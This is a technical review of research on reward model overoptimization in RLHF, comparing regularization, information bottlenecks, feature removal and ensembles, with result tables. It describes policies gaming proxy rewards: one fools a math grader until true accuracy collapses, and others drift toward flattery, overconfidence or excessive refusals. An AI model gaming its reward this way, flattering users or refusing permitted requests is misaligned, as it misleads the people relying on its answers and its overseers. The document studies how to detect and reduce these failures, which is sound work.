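Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, regularize the hidden states without shrinking anything. The head that outputs the score starts with random weights, so early in training it can push the pretrained features in unhelpful directions. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) therefore keeps the original word-predicting head alongside the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimizes

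(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss is low when the word-predicting head gives the preferred response a high probability. The hidden states have to remain useful for generating text while training also adapts them to support the score.

Yang and colleagues motivate this with a game between the reward model and an adversarial policy. The policy is trained to produce responses with high scores, subject to a KL penalty, and the reward model is trained to fit the comparisons while keeping that policy's scores low. Because the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, the game reduces to the preference loss plus two text losses, one of them the DPO loss. The final method, GRM, is only loosely connected to this game, because the scores determine the policy in the game, whereas GRM uses a separate head that shares only the hidden states.

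They trained reward models based on Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on held-out data from the same source and on unfamiliar benchmarks. HHH-Alignment, one of these benchmarks, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Reward model | Familiar data, 400,000 training pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | Familiar data, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs |
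|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score head trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| Standard training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.7 |

GRM improves accuracy slightly on familiar data and much more on unfamiliar data, especially when training comparisons are scarce. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, a version of GRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 78.3%.

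Training only the head is the most drastic simplification in the table, and it had the lowest accuracy. Ten times as much data did not improve it, which suggests that the pretrained features alone can't express the preferences. These results partly fill a gap left by the experiments on reward model size, because the number of trained weights changes while the pretrained model and the comparisons stay the same. However, the results measure accuracy, not gold reward.

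Label smoothing, which penalizes overconfident predictions, had no consistent effect. On RewardBench with 40,000 pairs, it raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1% but lowered the Gemma model's from 64.5% to 61.1%.

Yang and colleagues then optimized against reward models trained on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used best-of-n with up to 405 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats. With Mistral-based reward models, the gold reward at the largest n was about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for standard training. Beyond 4 nats, the standard model's gold reward stopped rising or fell, while GRM's kept rising. All the methods had the same KL divergence at each n, so smaller scores can't explain GRM's advantage.

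Part of the advantage might arise because the gold model was also a fine-tuned Mistral, and a method that preserves Mistral's features could keep a Mistral proxy similar to it. The advantage was larger for the Mistral proxies than for the Gemma ones, which fits this explanation. But the method also helped the Gemma proxies and raised accuracy on several outside benchmarks, which suggests that most of the benefit is real.

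The results were similar with reinforcement learning. The gold reward of the other methods began to fall early in training, while GRM's rose along with its proxy reward. This evidence is weaker because Yang and colleagues report these runs by training progress rather than at matched KL divergence, so differences in the size of the scores could contribute to the result. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, overoptimization became more severe for most of the other reward models, but GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

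GRM has as many trainable weights in the main network as a standard reward model, and nothing limits its scores. If it favours simplicity, it does so relative to the pretrained model, by favouring rewards that need only small changes to existing features. The text loss also teaches the network what preferred responses look like, and some of the improvement may come from this extra training signal instead of from a preference for simplicity.

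### Keeping the scores centred on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the size of the hidden states. The score is a product of three factors:

score = length of the head's weight vector × length of the hidden state × cosine of the angle between them

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the first factor stayed close to 1 throughout training. The preference loss always falls when the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so training moves their hidden states further apart. The hidden states increasingly vary in length, and a few become very long. The researchers argue that this makes the scores of unfamiliar responses unreliable, because those scores depend on lengths that training never controlled.

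Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, penalizes the square of the average score in each batch of training pairs:

penalty = (average of all scores in the batch)²

As written, the penalty's derivative is the same for every response in the batch and depends only on the batch average. Contrary to the paper's explanation, the penalty therefore doesn't pull back each score in proportion to its size or act most strongly on outliers. If one pair had scores of +10 and −10 and every other score was zero, the penalty would be zero. The paper's derivative belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which resembles one used in the 2018 Atari study.

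As written, the penalty does not limit the gap between the two scores in a pair. It keeps the overall average score near zero and weakly discourages score differences between prompts, neither of which the preference loss controls. Hong and colleagues found that the hidden states varied much less in length with the penalty than without it, but their explanation does not account for this.

They tested the reward models in four scenarios. The training data contained responses from 17 language models, and the test data had familiar or new prompts, combined with responses from the same 17 models or from four new ones. ArmoRM, a reward model that other researchers had found fairly resistant to biases, supplied the gold labels. The first row below shows accuracy, and the others show Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposites. The reward models are based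 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama:

| Test data | Standard loss | Sum-to-zero | Capped gap | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and models | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| New prompts | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| New models | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.450 |
| New prompts and models | 0.507 | 0.521 | 0.513 | 0.449 |

Responses from new models lowered agreement far more than new prompts did. This matters because optimization also produces responses in a style the reward model has not seen. The benefit of the penalty is small here, and it almost disappears for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.557 with and without the penalty on new prompts and models). Hong and colleagues report that the benefit grows with model size. In this part of the paper, they use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model improves on familiar data but not on new data, which is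 closer to overfitting.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one standard and one regularized. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the standard model but kept rising with the regularized one. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, and the paper reports no tuning. If the penalty also shrank the scores, the same coefficient would have restrained the second policy more, and that policy might have been at an earlier point on the same gold curve. The gold reward with the standard model also levelled off instead of collapsing, so these runs don't show whether the penalty prevents a collapse.

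A larger test is harder to explain by smaller scores alone. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a high-quality dataset and used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges the answers and a correction removes the advantage of length:

| Policy | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.6% |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.4% |
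| Trained with the regularized reward model | 1,337 | 9.0% |

The answers became 40% shorter, whereas weaker optimization should have kept them close to their original length. The penalty therefore seems to have changed which answers the reward model scored highly. The win rate differs by only 0.6 points.

Accuracy changed in a similar way. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs that differ only subtly, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs, but not on easy pairs, predicts the quality of the resulting policy. If so, the gain on hard pairs is worth the loss on easy ones.

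By one measure, the penalty helped by keeping the model's features richer, not by making them simpler. Hong and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states use. The standard model's effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the regularized model's was 33.5 and 33.6. The standard model had compressed its training data into fewer directions, and this compression did not carry over to new data.

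### Limiting the gap or the score

The last two columns of the table of test scenarios show more direct limits. The capped version replaces the preference loss with a hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), so widening the gap beyond m brings no further benefit. It did slightly better than the standard loss on new response models and slightly worse on the other data. The normalized version divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores, √(r(A)² + r(B)²), so the result cannot exceed √2 and multiplying both scores by the same factor does not increase it. This version did worst in every scenario. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information, so a penalty should restrain it without removing it.

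They also tried the opposite, a loss that widens the gap while pushing the scores of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected responses below zero. It was consistently less accurate than the standard loss. These results fit their view that large scores do harm, though the failure of normalization shows that the relationship isn't simple.

None of these losses strictly limits the score of a new response. A cap on the training gap only removes the incentive to widen it, so an unusual response can still receive an extreme score. A developer can guarantee a limit by squashing the score after training, for example with the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 then adds 0.76 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.04, so the policy gains little by making an already high score extreme.

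Squashing the scores leaves the order of responses unchanged, so it has no effect on best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, it limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With scores between −1 and 1, the KL divergence of the best policy can't exceed 2/β, which is 4 nats when β = 0.5. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the policy moving less, as it could if the scores were halved. Unlike halving, squashing shrinks large differences more than small ones, so it removes most of the reward for extreme scores and keeps the reward for ordinary improvements.

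Squashing reward scores can't correct a wrong ranking in the ordinary range of scores. If a reward model scores a long answer above a better short one, it still does so after squashing. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, squashing was one of two changes that kept training stable for longer, but the policy's style-corrected score fell slightly.

### Regularizing the policy's gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and apply the preference for smoothness to the policy. They maximize

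average proxy reward − γ × (size of the policy gradient)²

The policy gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's weights change. Penalizing its size steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward.

The argument is that sharp peaks are often errors. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than a small amount t, but the reward model separates them by more than K. The reward model must then be overconfident about that pair. If such pairs make up a fraction p of the policy's output, its preference loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

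2 × (σ(K) − σ(t))² × p

With K = 3, t = 0.5 and p = 0.1, this is about 0.02. The theorem linking flat maxima to fewer such pairs applies to policies that choose continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models choose discrete words, so for them the theory is only a motivation.

The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and computing the gradient again. In one set of experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

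Ackermann and colleagues first tested an indirect version, reference resets, which is also relevant to the confound between reward size and β. With resets, the KL penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the policy instead of from the starting policy, and training replaces the copy at regular intervals. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, k rounds at strength β give the same policy as one round at β/k. On a summarization task, resets and a weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher gold reward, which no fixed β matched. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, but it stayed at about 82% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

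Two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy rewards can produce policies of very different quality, so it is risky to rely too heavily on the formula for the best policy.

For the direct version, they trained Qwen policies on general instructions and searched for the best penalty strength for each method and model size, so an untuned β can't explain the results. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers. The win rates against reference answers were:

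| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Each run was also stopped early based on its win rate, which is measured by the judge whose preferences the reward model is meant to approximate. A developer who had to choose the stopping point from the proxy reward might find larger or smaller differences between the methods.

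The benefit depended on the accuracy of the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, from the initial fine-tuning onwards, to get three reward models of different accuracy:

| Run | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Second | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Third (most accurate reward model) | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

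Gradient regularization did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the strongest. This is the expected result if gradient regularization works by avoiding the reward model's errors, since a more accurate reward model has fewer of them. But there were only three runs, and their starting policies also differed.

More direct evidence comes from the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses during training, measured against labels from a gold model. Under strong gradient regularization, this loss fell below its initial value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets. The policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately than the policy's initial responses.

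The largest gains came with a different kind of proxy, a small language model that graded answers to school math problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy instead reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty in these experiments, and they used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization, so the difference between the two penalties is less certain than the drop in accuracy without them.

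Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this. The levelling curve in the length example has such a region beyond a length of 20, where its score hardly rises while the true value keeps falling. A policy that settled there would have a small gradient and a high proxy reward, so gradient regularization would not push it away.

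## Compressing representations and removing unwanted features

An information bottleneck controls which information about a response reaches the score, which penalties on weights and scores don't do. It compresses the response into a noisy summary, and the reward model computes the score from that summary alone. If developers already know which feature they want to remove, such as length, they can instead remove only that feature.

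### How an information bottleneck works

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the idea to reward models. Let X be the responses, S the summary and Y the preference label. The mutual information I(S; Y) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. Training aims to maximize

I(S; Y) − λ × I(X; S | Y)

where λ sets the strength of the compression. The second term is the information that S holds about the responses beyond what the label already reveals. Since S depends only on the responses, this equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y). The objective therefore rewards information about the label and charges for everything else in the summary.

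Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues optimize a bound. A language model reads a response and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the summary. Training draws each number at random from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the draws into a score r. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × (KL for chosen + KL for rejected)

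Each KL term measures how far the summary's distribution lies from a standard normal distribution. For a single number it is

KL = (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) / 2

A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 adds no penalty, because it is pure noise with no information about the response. Moving the mean to 2 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3 nats, so the change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough.

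### What compression keeps

Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck filters out spurious features such as length. But the objective defines relevance by the recorded labels, not by what people value. Length takes little information to store, and it predicts the labels in many preference datasets, so it counts as relevant unless the rest of the summary makes it redundant.

Stronger compression can discard quality before it discards a shortcut such as length. In an invented example, the summary can hold either length, which predicts 63% of labels and takes 1 nat to store, or the quality of the content, which predicts 75% and takes 5 nats. Length provides 0.034 nats of information about the label, and quality provides 0.131. The best summary under the objective holds quality when λ is below about 0.025, length when λ is between 0.025 and 0.035, and nothing when λ is higher.

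The bottleneck should be better at removing details that match the labels only by accident, such as those a network uses to memorize mislabelled pairs. Simulations by Miao and colleagues fit this expectation. They labelled responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data, and then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. With a standard reward model, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising, and label noise made the problem much worse. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising, with or without noise. Adding the bottleneck also helped more than enlarging the standard reward model, across sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and larger versions of InfoRM did better still.

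The penalty pulls the summaries towards zero, so it might also shrink the scores and keep the policy closer to its starting point. That is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because InfoRM did better than the standard reward model at every KL penalty setting tested. Strengthening the KL penalty on the policy helped the standard model up to a coefficient of 0.001, but lowered its final gold reward beyond that.

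Miao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. Against a standard reward model with a tuned KL penalty, InfoRM's results were:

| Test data | InfoRM wins | Ties | InfoRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 49.0% | 31.5% | 19.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 44.3% | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 38.5% | 35.2% | 26.3% |
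| Reddit summaries | 68.6% | 21.5% | 9.8% |

InfoRM's advantage is smallest on AlpacaFarm, the only test set that did not come from the same source as the training data. If the bottleneck mainly improved generalization to unfamiliar prompts, one would expect the advantage to be largest there. In the simulations, however, InfoRM held up much better than the standard reward model on unfamiliar prompts.

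### Detecting hacking from the summaries

The summaries can also help developers notice reward hacking without a gold reward. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were overcautious, ignored the user's request or repeated themselves. Most of the flagged responses had summaries far from those of the starting policy's responses. In reward models without a bottleneck, this distance was only weakly linked to hacking.

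To turn this into a single number, the paper groups the optimized policy's summaries into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest summary from the starting policy. It multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds up the results. If 100 responses are in clusters at a distance of 0.5, the total is 50. If ten of them instead form a cluster at a distance of 8, the total rises to 125. In a run with a standard reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM it remained much lower. A developer could stop training at such a jump, or use the measure to choose InfoRM's settings.

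*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clusters with a statistical test. The test fits a normal distribution to the starting policy's summaries and measures how far each new summary lies from the centre, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the numbers in the summaries. It flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution. A rising share of flagged responses indicates worse hacking. The link between hacking and outliers held for four language models and 15 datasets.

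They also subtract a penalty for this distance during reinforcement learning. An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes in token probabilities, even when they only lead to harmless changes of wording. The new penalty allows any change that doesn't make the summary unusual. Adding it further improved the policies in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

This kind of detection works only for information that the bottleneck keeps. If the summary doesn't record whether a cited source exists, a response with an invented source will look normal. Once training penalizes the distance, a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence that hacking has stopped.

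### Removing one feature at a time

ODIN, a 2024 method, targets length directly. According to Miao and colleagues, its reward model has two heads, which separate length from the actual preference. Developers use only the preference head's score for optimization.

Separating the two has a drawback, because people sometimes want a longer answer. Bu and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), found that a two-head design of this type reduced the correlation between score and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

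Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. To find a direction for length, they take correct answers to the same math problems in a short version (171 words on average) and a long one (477 words). They average the hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction p and a response's hidden state h, they compute the score from

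h − α(p · h)p

instead of h. With α = 1, the score no longer depends on the part of h that lies along p.

Removing these directions did little damage to general accuracy. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% without the length direction and stayed at 70.1% without a direction for expressed doubt. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each grade-school math problem. Among answers to the same problem, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

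Removal is harder when the feature is partly informative. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model preferred. A good reward model should prefer high confidence only when the answer is right. The table shows the correlation between the preferred confidence and correctness as they removed more of the confidence directions:

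| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The same directions evidently contain both a bias and useful information, in proportions that differ between models. Flattery was even harder to reduce. The reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm.

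### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* makes the edit in the head instead of the hidden state. If the head computes a score w · h, this is the same operation, because

w · (h − α(p · h)p) = (w − α(p · w)p) · h

The method differs in how it finds the directions. It pairs good answers with "hacked" versions that each have one planted flaw, and keeps only the pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed version. For each type of flaw, it then averages the difference between the two answers' hidden states to get one direction.

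The pairs come from a new benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of flaw. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then added flaws, such as invented authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length nearly the same, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general benchmark.

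The table shows how often each reward model preferred the good answer on the 967 test pairs. The last two columns give the rates before and after the edit, for the three or four types of flaw the edit targeted and for all other types:

| Reward model | Parameters | All flaws, before the edit | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
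| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
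| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

Before the edit, the 20-billion-parameter model ranked third, behind models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so size alone didn't determine the ranking. Differences between model families can matter more than size. The two 8-billion-parameter models are 12 points apart, though both build on versions of Llama 3. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model did better by 10 points.

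The edit raised the average rate on targeted flaws from 62% to 86% in the paper's table, though the gain given in the text is slightly smaller. Fine-tuning on the same examples, mixed with general preference data, reached only 70%. The rate on other flaws fell slightly for three of the eight models.

The best edit strength was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. At 1, the unwanted directions have no effect on the score. Above 1, the score penalizes them, so at 2.5 a weight of 0.4 becomes −0.6. The edits therefore reverse the effect of some features instead of making the reward depend on fewer of them, and this could penalize good answers that share those features. Results on the hard part of RM-Bench show signs of this. Editing the GRM model raised its accuracy on chat from 32% to 64% but lowered its accuracy on math from 36% to 29%.

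The unwanted features also overlap. Removing only a shared direction for polish and elaboration lowered the rate on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each flaw's direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. All of these results come from fixed pairs of answers. The experiments did not include optimizing a policy against the edited reward models.

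### When a correction moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues did optimize a policy against a corrected reward, and the correction did harm. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response. They repeated each setting four times:

| | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
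|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence became a worse predictor of which answers were right.

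Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still pushes the policy toward high scores after one feature is corrected, so the policy shifts to other features that the reward model scores highly. Here the likely substitute is confidence. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedges add length, so a length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop them.

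Accuracy and confidence barely changed in the runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. The reason for the harm is less certain. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the policy came to rely more on the reward model's preference for confidence. Training without the penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, so there was little length hacking to remove, yet the strongest penalty pushed responses well below their original length. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from an excessive penalty. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

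A 2025 experiment on three other policies had a similar result. Even with a length penalty, quality declined late in training, this time because the policies refused too many requests. The experiment did not measure whether the penalty increased refusals.

To classify what a correction can do, Lamparth and colleagues ask how it changes the true reward and whether it changes any other unwanted feature:

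| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The run with the strongest penalty is classified as harmful substitution. The classification can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction, since a length correction fitted to human preferences may differ from one fitted to an AI judge's preferences.

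### Why fixed tests cannot tell removal from relocation

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it includes the true reward of every response.

Their proof uses three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. In the test data the three are independent, so the correction simply subtracts length and leaves confidence + quality. In the starting policy's responses, however, the features can be correlated. If they are normally distributed there, the correction changes the average of each remaining feature in the best policy by

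change = −(covariance of the feature with length) / β

With a KL coefficient of β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
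| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test data, so any score computed from the test data is also the same. The correction helps when the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and hurts when they tend to be better.

In this table, length and confidence have negative covariances, so confidence rises as length falls. The published proof uses positive covariances, so both fall together. The proof works with either sign because Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts any change in another unwanted feature as redirection, even an improvement. Their "substitution" therefore includes cases in which bias has not shifted to another feature.

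The theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. It also applies only when the test data differ from the starting policy's responses. If they match and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by weighting each test response in proportion to e^(r/β), although the estimate is unreliable if the optimized policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produced.

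A published length correction shows how a fixed test can mislead. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

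The two measures can diverge because some prompts need longer answers. Suppose one prompt gets 100-word answers that score about 1, another gets 300-word answers that score about 3, and length doesn't affect the score within either prompt. The fitted curve then rises by 0.01 per word. After the correction, a 320-word answer to the second prompt scores 0.4 below an equally good 280-word answer, so the correction has created a bias against length.

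When the corrected reward models chose among 64 general-purpose answers, two chose slightly better answers than before and two chose slightly worse ones. On math problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method, which builds its direction from answers to the same prompt, improved four of five models' choices among general-purpose answers, but the fifth model's corrected choices beat its original ones only 46% of the time.

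### Checking the policy instead

Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can identify the outcome by measuring how the true reward and every other unwanted feature differ between the policies that result with and without the correction. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to estimate the true reward well and to list every unwanted feature, and a policy can still exploit a feature that is missing from the list.

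They recommend running best-of-n or brief reinforcement learning from at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because a change in spread alone can alter how far the policy moves. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution, although 12 showed that the policy's true performance improved.

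### When removal should work

Removing a feature should work if people don't value it and no other shortcut is correlated with it in the policy's responses. Some robot tasks nearly meet these conditions, which may be why removing distractors helped so much in Reacher. Length in written answers meets neither, because longer answers are sometimes better and length is correlated with other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for differences between models and prompts, they found that replies endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, though their training runs showed no significant increase in it.

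Developers can check whether a feature carries something valuable by removing it gradually. If partial removal raises the true reward but full removal lowers it, full removal was too strong a correction. If no amount of removal helps, the feature probably carried information that people care about. Full removal was too strong for the AllenAI model in Fein and colleagues' confidence test. Removing half of the confidence directions made the preferred confidence a better guide to correctness, but removing all of them made it a worse guide than it was in the unmodified model.

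## Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Each member can be as large and flexible as a reward model used alone, but errors that differ between members partly cancel, so the combined reward has fewer accidental spikes than a typical member.

In the length example, the flexible reward was equally likely to rise or fall beyond a length of 5, so it misled the policy half the time. Suppose five such rewards rise or fall independently, by 0.75 points per unit of length. Their average is flatter, so a KL penalty can restrain the policy more easily, but the average still rises half the time, whenever three or more of the rewards do. Taking the lowest of the five scores works much better, because the policy then goes past 5 only if all five rewards rise, a 1-in-32 chance.

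### Three ways to combine scores

If the members give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, the usual formulas are

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

penalized mean = mean − λ × (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five members score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.6. The mean favours the disputed response, 3 to 2.6, because of a single high score. The minimum favours the other one, 2.6 to 2. So does the penalized mean with λ = 0.5, because the disputed scores have a variance of 4, which lowers their result to 1. In the length example, the same penalty stops the policy at a length of about 5.3 if three members rise and 6.25 if four do. If all five rise, none of the formulas stops it.

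Taking the minimum of the members' scores works only if those scores share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one member scored every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, the minimum would always be that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. This penalty acts on every pair separately, whereas Hong and colleagues' penalty acts on the batch average.

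### Five small reward models against one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between human labelers. They trained all members of an ensemble on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the score head.

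Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model, under best-of-n on up to 12,500 responses (8.4 nats). Using the ensemble's minimum or penalized mean showed no overoptimization, but using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so smaller scores can't explain the gains.

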